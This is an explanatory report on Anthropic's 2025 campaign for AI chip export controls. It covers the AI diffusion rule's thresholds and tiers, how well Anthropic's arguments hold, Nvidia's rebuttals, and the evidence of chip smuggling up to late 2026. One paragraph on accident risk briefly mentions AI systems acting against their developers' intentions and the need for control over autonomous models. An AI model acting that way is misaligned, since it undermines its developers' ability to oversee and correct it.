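# Anthropic's 2025 campaign for AI chip export controls and its public dispute with Nvidia

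## What did US chip controls and the AI diffusion rule do?

Anthropic, a US AI company that develops the Claude models, asked the US government in March and April 2025 to tighten its export controls on advanced AI chips. Export controls legally require exporters to get a government licence before sending sensitive products or technology to certain countries or buyers. Most of these chips came from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Nvidia mocked Anthropic's claims about chip smuggling, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly criticised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

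Much of the dispute concerned the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually called the AI diffusion rule. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. In May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials not to apply it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

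### Why the United States controls AI chips

To train an AI model, developers feed data through a program and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, until the outputs improve. Training a large model takes an enormous number of multiplications, many of which can run at the same time on data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H100. Developers wire thousands of these chips into a cluster, and the resulting computing power is usually called compute. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), records that leading developers had raised the compute behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade and planned clusters many times larger by 2030. BIS treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

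Chips are also easier to control than the other ingredients because chips such as the H100 have to be physically shipped. Developers have published many of the basic model designs, and a thief can copy stolen weights to any country in moments.

BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and some of the machines for making them to China in October 2022. It expected foreign military and intelligence services to use advanced AI for faster decisions, logistics and autonomous systems. It also expected the chips to improve the calculations used to design weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and it was concerned about mass surveillance of citizens. In October 2023, BIS changed the technical limits and extended the controls to more countries and to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operated. In December 2024, it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory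 that AI chips need beside their processors.

### The H20 and the unit of measurement

Nvidia designed chips for the Chinese market to stay within these limits. The 2022 controls applied only to chips whose links to other chips exceeded a set speed, so Nvidia sold the H800, an H100 with slower links. The October 2023 changes extended the controls to the H800, and Nvidia replaced it with the H20.

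To see how the H20 stayed legal one needs the unit in which BIS measures chips, total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The multiplication by bit length makes chips comparable, because a chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

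989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, but it holds only when the chip can skip zeros in the data, and BIS does not count it.

In early 2025, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence for export to China. Below that level, BIS also considered performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Chips between 2,400 and 4,800 TPP were controlled if their density was at least 1.6, and chips between 1,600 and 2,400 TPP if it was at least 3.2. For the less powerful of these chips, exporters could give BIS advance notice instead of obtaining a licence. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9. Both figures are just below the thresholds of 2,400 TPP and 3.2 density.

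The H20 therefore has about 15% of the H100's processing performance, but its memory is larger (96 gigabytes against 80) and faster. Memory speed matters a great deal when a finished model answers users, and neither TPP nor performance density measures it.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the best American models on some tasks, at a much lower reported training cost, which raised the question of whether chip controls still mattered. Amodei argued later that month, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that they mattered more than before. He reasoned that when a new technique makes training cheaper, companies spend as much or more to get a better model, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. Access to chips would therefore decide whether China could match the United States. Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything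 would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.

### What the diffusion rule added

BIS's earlier controls covered even small numbers of chips going to particular destinations, while the AI diffusion rule covered large numbers going almost anywhere. BIS cited credible press reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries outside the controls. It also wanted the clusters that could train the most advanced models to be located in places with a low risk of theft or misuse.

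BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect while the public can still comment. It appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 15 January 2025. Companies had until 15 May to comply, except with some of the data centre security requirements, which had a deadline of 15 January 2026. Comments were also due by 15 May.

The rule required a licence for advanced chips sent to any country, with exceptions that were more generous for some countries than for others. It divided countries into three groups, which commentators soon called tiers.

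Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 others: Canada, twelve European countries (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Ireland, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland), Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies based there, with no parent company outside the group, could generally buy chips without a licence or a cap. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the group or rent those companies enough computing power to train the most advanced AI models.

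Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. BIS kept its strict rules for these countries and reviewed license applications under a presumption of denial. The presumption also applied to companies based there that wanted chips for use abroad.

Tier 2 was the rest of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Nearly everything new in the rule concerned these countries.

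### How many chips a Tier 2 buyer could get

A Tier 2 buyer could obtain up to 26,900,000 TPP without a licence. Divided by the H100's 15,824, that is almost exactly 1,700 chips.

*License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), set the limit per buyer per calendar year, counting shipments from all sellers together. "Buyer" meant the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so a firm could not increase its allowance by ordering through several subsidiaries. The buyer had to certify that it was still under the limit, and the seller had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days of the export. The seller also had to notify BIS before any single shipment of about 200 H100s or more. However, BIS did not review the purchase, and two companies with separate owners had separate allowances. Anthropic later asked for a lower threshold.

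Beyond 1,700 H100s a year the buyer needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the licensed chips in that country reached 790,000,000 TPP, a cap for the whole period from 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Once a country reached its cap, BIS would refuse further licences. BIS counted only chips it had licensed, so purchases under the no-licence threshold did not count toward the cap. Chips that broke down or left the country stopped counting. Each application had to include a purchase order for the actual number of chips, and a licence generally lasted one year.

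The table converts the main Tier 2 limits in the same way.

| Limit | TPP | H100s, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| No-licence threshold, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Country cap with government assurances, at most | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Validated company in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
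| Validated company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The limits are so close to round numbers of H100s that BIS probably chose them in H100s and then converted them to TPP. Because the rule counted TPP, newer chips would have used up an allowance faster. A buyer of Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, would have reached the no-licence threshold at around 750 chips.

### How a buyer or a country could earn more

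A government could get its country's cap raised, up to double, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. This is the government-to-government agreement that recurs in the later debate. BIS's list of countries that had given such assurances was empty when it published the rule.

A company could apply to become a "validated end user", a data-centre owner vetted in advance by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A company from a Tier 2 country received a separate allowance in each country where it was approved. This allowance grew from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027 and did not count against the country cap (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). BIS set the schedule to keep these companies about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models.

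Applicants had to meet the government's FedRAMP High standard for cloud security, vet their staff, and report their chip inventory twice a year. They could not have ties to the Chinese military or depend on advanced AI chips from Chinese companies. The rule is not entirely consistent about the role of the applicant's government. One passage requires an arrangement between that government and the United States for approval, but another makes such assurances optional.

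Companies from Tier 1 countries, which included the big American cloud providers, could get a single approval for data centres in both Tier 1 and Tier 2. They could place at most 25% of their total AI computing power outside Tier 1 and at most 7% in any one Tier 2 country, and an American company had to keep at least half of it in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries and up to 70,000 in a single one, such as India. Those 70,000 would be more than India's country cap, so a Tier 2 country could host far more than 50,000 H100s if vetted companies owned most of them.

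### Model weights

The rule also created the first licence requirement for model weights, on the reasoning that someone who steals an advanced model's weights no longer needs the chips to train one. The requirement covered unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS would deny licences by default for recipients from outside Tier 1. Companies from Tier 1 countries could store such weights without a licence outside Tier 3, in facilities that met the security requirements. The requirement also covered foreign models trained on chips subject to US controls.

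Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. Closed models weaker than the best open one were also exempt, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. Customers in other countries could still use even the most advanced models over the internet, because only transferring the weights required a licence.

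Large training runs typically reach about 40% of a chip's peak speed. At that rate, one buyer's yearly allowance of 1,700 H100s would need more than four and a half years to reach the 10^26-operation threshold, so it was far too small for training a model of that scale. A whole country's cap of 50,000 H100s, gathered in a single cluster, would need about two months, though BIS expected the most advanced developers to have moved well past that threshold by 2027.

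### Main events, January to June 2025

- 13 January: BIS announces the AI diffusion rule, and publishes it two days later.
- Late January: Amodei publishes the essay on DeepSeek and export controls.
- 6 March: Anthropic sends the government its submission on the AI Action Plan.
- 15 April: Nvidia discloses that the H20 now needs a licence for China.
- 30 April: Anthropic publishes its comment on the diffusion rule.
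- 1 May: Nvidia publicly rejects Anthropic's smuggling claims.
- 13 May: BIS announces that it will rescind the rule and not enforce it.
- 11 June: Huang criticises Amodei at a technology fair in Paris.

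## What did Anthropic ask the government for, and does its reasoning hold?

Anthropic made its requests in two filings. On 6 March, Anthropic (2025) replied to the White House's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. The reply covered six subjects, from testing models for national security risks to adding 50 gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027, and about one of its ten pages was on chip controls. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April, dealt only with the diffusion rule and gave the reasoning at much greater length.

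| Subject | 6 March submission | 29 April comment |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Control it | Welcomes the new licence requirement |
| Countries at high risk of smuggling | Must sign a government-to-government agreement before hosting more than 50,000 US chips | The same, and the agreement must also cover remote use of the chips from China |
| No-licence threshold | Lower it | Lower it |
| BIS | More money for enforcement | More money, analysis and monitoring |
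| Secure Tier 2 countries | No request | Let them change tier or obtain more chips |
| Timing | No request | Keep the rule and its deadlines in force during any revision |

A country signing such an agreement would have to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. The rule already let governments give assurances in return for a higher cap. Anthropic wanted to make these assurances compulsory for risky countries, though it named no such countries in either filing. Anthropic's limit counts chips rather than processing performance, so a country could host 50,000 of Nvidia's B200s, equal in performance to about 114,000 H100s, without an agreement. Anthropic did not propose a new figure for the no-licence threshold, leaving that to the End-User Review Committee, which has members from four government departments.

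### Why Anthropic wanted the H20 controlled

Anthropic conceded that the H20 was worse than the H100 for initial training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. It was concerned about reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts problems many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make better attempts more likely. Generating these attempts is called sampling, and Anthropic considered it fundamental to the methods then producing the biggest improvements.

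A model generates text one word or part of a word at a time, and the chip reads the model's weights from memory each time. Memory speed therefore often limits text generation more than arithmetic speed does. BIS's formula leaves out memory, so the H20, which has fast memory, could be legal to export and very useful.

Citing press reports, Anthropic said in its April comment that Chinese orders in early 2025 came to 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion, on top of about a million shipped in 2024. In processing performance, those 1.3 million chips equal about 195,000 H100s. If memory speed were the only limit, they would equal at least 1.3 million H100s. The real figure is between the two, because a chip that writes many answers at once reads the model's weights only once for all of them, and processing speed then becomes the limit again. Even so, the H20 request is the best supported of Anthropic's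 technical points.

### The argument from compute

Anthropic's wider case starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves predictably with its size, its training data and the compute used to train it. If more compute makes models more capable, the country with the most compute can build the best models. The controls set a fixed technical limit, so China stays with older chips while American chips keep improving, and the gap grows. Anthropic expected "powerful AI", systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks, by late 2026 or 2027. The first country to build it would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". Controls would therefore matter most in the years just before it arrives, and a pause would only give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips.

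The comment's evidence for the compounding was an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that American labs had increased their training compute about fivefold a year since late 2021 and Chinese labs about threefold. At those rates the gap grows by two thirds every year, although Epoch AI considered some of its estimates for individual Chinese models speculative.

The evidence on stockpiling is weaker. Anthropic's main example was the rush of H20 orders. But the headline of a Reuters report it cited for the chip's sales attributes the jump to Chinese companies adopting DeepSeek's models, so some of the buying was probably ordinary demand.

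Anthropic also gave slightly different dates for powerful AI. Its forecast was "late 2026 or 2027" in the March submission and "late 2026 or early 2027" in a web summary of that submission. The April comment at one point gives 18 to 36 months, which runs from late October 2026 to late April 2028. None of these periods has ended yet.

### Ten times the cost by 2027

The comment's most striking number is that by 2027 countries using older, export-compliant chips could face training costs ten times higher than those with current ones. It also states that chips double in power every two years. A tenfold gap then takes:

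2 × log₂(10) ≈ 6.6 years

Counting back from 2027 gives mid-2020, so the claim describes a country still using chips from about 2020. China was not in that position in 2025.

Anthropic took the figure from *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, but cited it under a different title. The report assumes that chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years and that China gets nothing better than Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. At that rate, a tenfold gap in performance per dollar takes 7.0 years to develop, so China would be that far behind in 2027. Scharre called the projection an upper bound and made it conditional on the controls being "maximally effective", a condition Anthropic left out when it cited the figure.

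Chinese companies had legally bought newer chips. Scharre mentioned about 100,000 A800s and H800s. The H800 matches the processing performance of the H100, a 2022 chip, so by the same arithmetic a company with H800s would face a cost penalty of about five times in 2027.

Anthropic left out a finding in Scharre's report that better training methods were halving the compute needed for a given level of performance every 8.4 months. At that rate, better methods alone would make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage in 28 months. Scharre concluded that a country cut off from new chips would reach any given capability only two to three years late, if new methods remained widely available.

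Anthropic's argument could still hold despite this, but it now depends on how much a delay matters. Controls of this kind delay a rival, and two or three years matter a great deal if the first country to build powerful AI gains a lasting advantage, but much less if the second country can do the same things soon afterwards. The early date both helps and weakens the argument. Scharre's projected penalty was about fivefold for 2025 and grows over time, so the gap will be smaller if powerful AI arrives sooner.

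### Performance per watt

The comment compared how many trillion operations per second each chip performs per watt, to show that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, was falling behind.

| Chip | Year | Trillion operations per second | Watts | Per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 750 | 1.04 |
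| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |

The arithmetic is right. Nvidia improved by 167% in four years and Huawei by 14% in five, so Huawei went from slightly ahead of Nvidia to half its level. But Nvidia's improvement amounts to a doubling every 2.8 years, slower than the two-year doubling used for the tenfold claim. If both companies continued at these rates, Nvidia's advantage per watt would be just under fourfold in 2027.

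Four chips are weak evidence of a trend, and electricity is only part of the cost of training. It may also be the part that troubles China least. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes Huawei as building data centres that draw on the country's abundant energy. Huawei's greater difficulty is making enough chips. The comment reported that only about 20% of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips came out of the factory free of defects, and that this share had not improved over several years.

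### What DeepSeek's founder said

Anthropic's April comment also cited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as acknowledging that the chip embargo was the company's main constraint and that Chinese labs might need up to four times more computing power than American ones for the same results. A day later, Anthropic's blog post about the comment, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), said that chip restrictions were "requiring them to use 2-4x more power". Unlike the comment, the post blamed the restrictions for the extra use, and it replaced "computing power" with "power", which a reader would take for electricity.

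Liang's fourfold figure comes from a July 2024 interview, available in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice the compute because their model designs and training techniques were weaker, and twice again because they learned less from the same data. Neither factor concerns chips, and Liang added that DeepSeek was working to close these gaps.

Asked about fundraising elsewhere in the interview, Liang said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Anthropic was therefore right that DeepSeek's founder saw the controls as the main obstacle, but wrong to offer the fourfold figure as a measure of their effect. The figure measured a gap in know-how, which chip export controls do not create and a good lab can close by itself.

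### Orders just under the limit

The case for a lower no-licence threshold has a similar flaw. Anthropic put the price of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, a plausible $23,500 or so per chip. It warned in the blog post that people could make "multiple purchases just under this limit" to avoid scrutiny.

The rule limited how many chips each buyer could order without a licence per year, not per order, so a second order of 1,699 chips in the same year would have needed one. A buyer could still have ordered in December and again in January. To split a large purchase, a smuggler would have needed several companies with no visible common owner. Ten of them could have bought 17,000 H100s a year for $400 million without any review by BIS.

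That is a real weakness, and the April comment mentioned Chinese shell companies in third countries. But cutting the threshold to 500 chips would help less than Anthropic suggested. It would raise the number of companies needed to buy the same 17,000 chips from 10 to 34. Smuggling would take more work and BIS would have more chances to notice it, but BIS would also have to review many honest orders. Checking who owns the buyers would address the problem more directly, and that depends on BIS getting the extra funding Anthropic requested.

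### Would data centres have moved abroad?

In April Anthropic also argued that without the rule's limits on foreign compute, data centres for the most advanced AI would move abroad, as solar panel and battery manufacturing had. This argument had little to do with China's access to chips. Some governments were offering American companies hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and energy. Within three to five years the United States might depend on foreign data centres for its own needs.

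The government never enforced those limits, so there is now some evidence of what happened without them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute in Washington, found that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates, 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 was in the United States by October 2026. The two measures are not identical, but neither suggests a large shift of AI compute out of the country in the first year and a half.

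However, Anthropic's deadline falls between 2028 and 2030, and parts of its reasoning have held up. It argued that chips were too scarce for companies to build both at home and abroad, and CNAS (2026) reported that chip production had become a binding constraint on the whole buildout. Carnegie also called the American lead fragile, but it pointed to grid capacity, permits and political opposition at home. In its own March submission, Anthropic had also warned that developers might have to go overseas if the country did not build enough power supply. Export controls can keep chips in the country, but they do not add the grid capacity needed to run them.

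The comparison with solar panels is also loose. Chinese manufacturers took over the solar industry, whereas Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An American-owned data centre in the Gulf carries security risks, but it would not mean that the United States had lost the AI industry.

### The gap in late 2026

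Anthropic's expectation about compute has largely come true. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in China, including chips made there. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, and their share was falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips. Huawei has not made up the shortfall. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected it to produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Cottier and Bye estimated from satellite images that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

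The gap between models is much smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, which was 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights.

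Raschka's method has limits, because labs may reach a score privately long before they release anything, and one index can hide weaknesses. Other measurements give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train for. In May 2026, Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

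Critics take the small gap as evidence that the controls have failed. An essay on the website Lawfare argued that three years of escalating restrictions had not created a lasting gap, and that the gap had narrowed. That conclusion does not follow so easily, for several reasons.

Many of the chips behind Chinese models were American. DeepSeek had gathered 10,000 A100s before the controls began, and Chinese companies legally bought about a million H20s in 2024. Smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Adding the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries probably brings the share to almost half, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Renting is generally legal and growing fast. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post,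 put it at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Financing documents, which Moonshot disputes, reportedly show that it rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Because the controls leaked in these ways, their results are little guide to what tight controls would do.

Chinese labs may also have gained from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. How much they gained is contested. 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot replied that the improvement in its earlier Kimi K3 came mainly from its own architecture. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved again after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation.

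A large lead in compute can also amount to a lead of only months. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year, the April comment's figure for American labs, and that better methods add a factor of 2.7 a year, as Scharre's 8.4 months imply. Effective compute then grows about 13.5-fold a year, and a country with a seventh of the compute that otherwise keeps pace would be about nine months behind. National totals also matter less than how much compute one developer can put into one model. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that a fivefold American lead in compute could mean a lead of three to six months in models because many competing companies share the American chips.

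Still, three or four months is less than nine. Anthropic's premise that capability follows compute also looks too simple. The best American open-weight model by Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days, almost twice as far as Kimi, although Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI compute. Talent, methods and priorities evidently matter a lot too. Anthropic had also warned that weakening or dropping the rule "could permanently cede AI leadership" to China. Nineteen months after the government dropped it, American companies were still ahead, though their lead was small enough to worry anyone who believes the AI race is winner-take-all.

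According to the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Washington and the American labs moved in November 2026 to block smuggling, foreign rental and distillation all at once. If the Chinese labs fall well behind over the next year or two, that would be stronger evidence for Anthropic's view than anything available so far.

### Rivalry, misuse and accidents

Some readers concerned with AI safety had a different objection, that the filings stress rivalry with China and misuse by bad actors but hardly mention accidents, meaning harm from AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. That description is accurate. The March submission discusses biological weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of models. The closest it comes to accidents is one line near the end of a list, where Anthropic requests a study of how to ensure "sufficient control over" models that act with a high degree of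 independence. The April comment doesn't mention accidents. If anything, its claim that the first nation to build powerful AI gains a decisive advantage is a reason to hurry, which would make accidents more likely.

The administration had asked how to maintain American dominance in AI, and Anthropic probably chose the arguments most likely to persuade it. Anthropic also asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, whose testing could reveal accident risks as well as misuse. In a 2026 essay about two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic tied chip controls to safety more directly, arguing that engagement with China on AI safety was most likely to succeed if the United States had first defended its lead in compute. That is possible, since a government that is clearly behind may gain more from an agreement, but it may also have less reason to trust the country that cut off its chips.

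## How did Nvidia and Jensen Huang answer, and was the smuggling real?

Nvidia opposed the diffusion rule before Anthropic had filed anything. In a January 2025 statement, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass" of more than 200 pages, drafted in secret. He argued that it would weaken American companies abroad without improving US security, and that it covered technology already common in gaming PCs. The statement doesn't mention smuggling, although BIS had cited Chinese purchases through other countries as a main reason for the rule.

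Nvidia replied on 1 May, a day after Anthropic's blog post, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions*. A spokesperson told CNBC that American firms should innovate rather than tell "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" smuggled in "baby bumps" or "alongside live lobsters". The spokesperson added that China had half of the world's AI researchers, with capable experts at every level of the technology. TechSpot also quoted the line "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI".

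In *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*, Nolan (2025) reported Anthropic's response that national security was bigger than any one company's interest and that shell companies and smuggling were well documented. Nvidia's point about researchers is somewhat persuasive, because Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. But DeepSeek's founder had such researchers and still named the chip bans as the company's problem.

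### The false pregnancy and the lobsters

Both incidents happened. In November 2022, customs officers at Gongbei Port in Zhuhai stopped a woman returning to mainland China from Macau. She had 202 Intel processors and nine iPhones under a fake silicone belly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly*. Alder Lake processors are for ordinary PCs, and shops in China sold them legally. She was probably trying to avoid import tax. TechEBlog's *China Customs Woman Smuggle Intel CPUs Fake Pregnancy* gives this explanation, and Digital Trends' *Smuggler caught with 160 Intel CPUs strapped to his body* suggests the same motive in a similar case.

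The lobsters were in the boot of a car leaving Hong Kong on 28 April 2023. The driver had declared the car empty, but Hong Kong Customs (2023) found about 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 "high-value computer display cards". PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs* gives the model as the Nvidia Quadro K2200, a graphics card from 2014 that sold for about $160. It performs about 1.3 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers:

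1.3 × 32 ≈ 42 TPP

The lowest limit in the US controls was 1,600 TPP (total processing performance). The 70 cards together had less than a fifth of the processing performance of one H100. At $160 each, they cost about half as much in total as one H100.

Neither case involved evading export controls, although Anthropic had presented both as creative ways "to circumvent" them. Nvidia was wrong to call them tales, since customs officers had photographed the goods. Its reply is accurate only about heavy data-centre equipment, and Anthropic had not claimed that anyone hid a server in a fake pregnancy belly.

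### The Korean and Singapore cases

Anthropic's comment also described an operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China through a South Korean company between August 2020 and August 2023. The chips were worth $12 million:

$12,000,000 ÷ 53,000 ≈ $226 per chip

That is about a hundredth of the price of an H100, so these were almost certainly not AI accelerators. The United States had not yet imposed its controls on AI chips during the first 26 of the 36 months. The case still shows that a middleman in an allied country could ship controlled electronics for three years. But the diffusion rule put South Korea in Tier 1, where companies could buy chips almost freely, so the rule would have done little to stop shipments by this route.

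The Singapore case is much more serious. In February 2025, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived server suppliers about who would receive the machines. The Singapore government said the servers had gone to Malaysia and that it did not know whether they had stayed there. Anthropic wrote that the prosecutors had alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but it was local news media, not the prosecutors, that named DeepSeek. At about $23,500 a chip, $390 million would buy about 16,600 H100s, or somewhat fewer after paying for the rest of each server.

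The four cases show that people lie to customs officers and suppliers, and the Singapore case suggests that they did so on a large scale, but none of them proves that large numbers of AI chips reached China. Anthropic cited better evidence in the same paragraph, a January 2025 report by The Information that several smuggling networks regularly handled deals of more than $100 million. Nvidia would have had much less to mock if Anthropic had put that report first and left out the lobster example.

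### "No evidence of any AI chip diversion"

Huang went further than the spokesperson on 17 May, four days after the government said it would rescind the rule. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he told Bloomberg News in Taipei, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025) and Fortune. He cited the size of a Grace Blackwell system, which joins up to 72 of Nvidia's AI chips and weighs nearly two tons, and said Nvidia's customers knew the rules and monitored themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence’* applied the remark only to Grace Blackwell, but Huang said "any AI chip".

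The argument from size fails even for the largest systems, because diverting servers does not require hiding them. A company in a permitted country can order them, lie about where they will be used, and ship them onward with an ordinary freight firm. Nvidia also sold H100s in much smaller servers and as single cards. When Huang spoke, the Singapore charges had been public for almost three months.

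### Estimates and prosecutions since then

In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist estimated for CNAS that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, the estimate relied heavily on press reports about dealers and deals, which explains its wide range.

Nvidia legally shipped about a million H20s to China that year, equal in processing performance to about 150,000 H100s. If the median estimate is right and most of the smuggled chips were H100s, smuggling brought in nearly as much processing performance as the legal trade.

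American prosecutors have since supplied firmer evidence. In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged four people in Florida over a scheme that it said had sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In December it announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling, which is much stronger evidence than a press report. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, a newer chip with more memory. The controls were meant to keep both chips out of China. According to the department, workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

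In the largest case, federal prosecutors in 2026 charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China through shell companies in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *After $2.5 billion Supermicro smuggling bust, Nvidia CEO urges company to fix*. These are allegations, but if one group could handle $2.5 billion, CNAS's median of 140,000 chips is plausible, since those chips would be worth about $3.3 billion at the H100 price used above. Epoch AI's later estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute also suggests a large trade.

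Huang responded to the Supermicro case by urging the company to improve its compliance. Days earlier, prosecutors in Taiwan had begun the island's first formal crackdown on illegal exports of AI hardware, according to Techstrong IT.

### Megaspeed and the Senate testimony

The US government has been examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for its data centres, diverted some of them to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. This investigation did more than any other to change Nvidia's public position.

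On 3 December 2026, Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee. The chairman, Tim Scott, opened with concerns about smuggling, middlemen in other countries and Chinese developers' remote use of chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott asked Huang whether there was smuggling, through Megaspeed or anyone else. "Regretfully," Huang replied, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*).

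Huang said that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell computers to data centres and cloud companies, and that chips leak along the way. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him blaming "our customers' customers' customer". Anthropic had described the problem similarly in 2025, when it warned about shell companies in third countries.

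Huang insisted, however, that Nvidia itself had followed all export laws and had not knowingly diverted chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes the more careful wording of the opening statement, that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to a buyer it "believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". That wording does not address what Nvidia should have suspected. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling in the Megaspeed case but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating.

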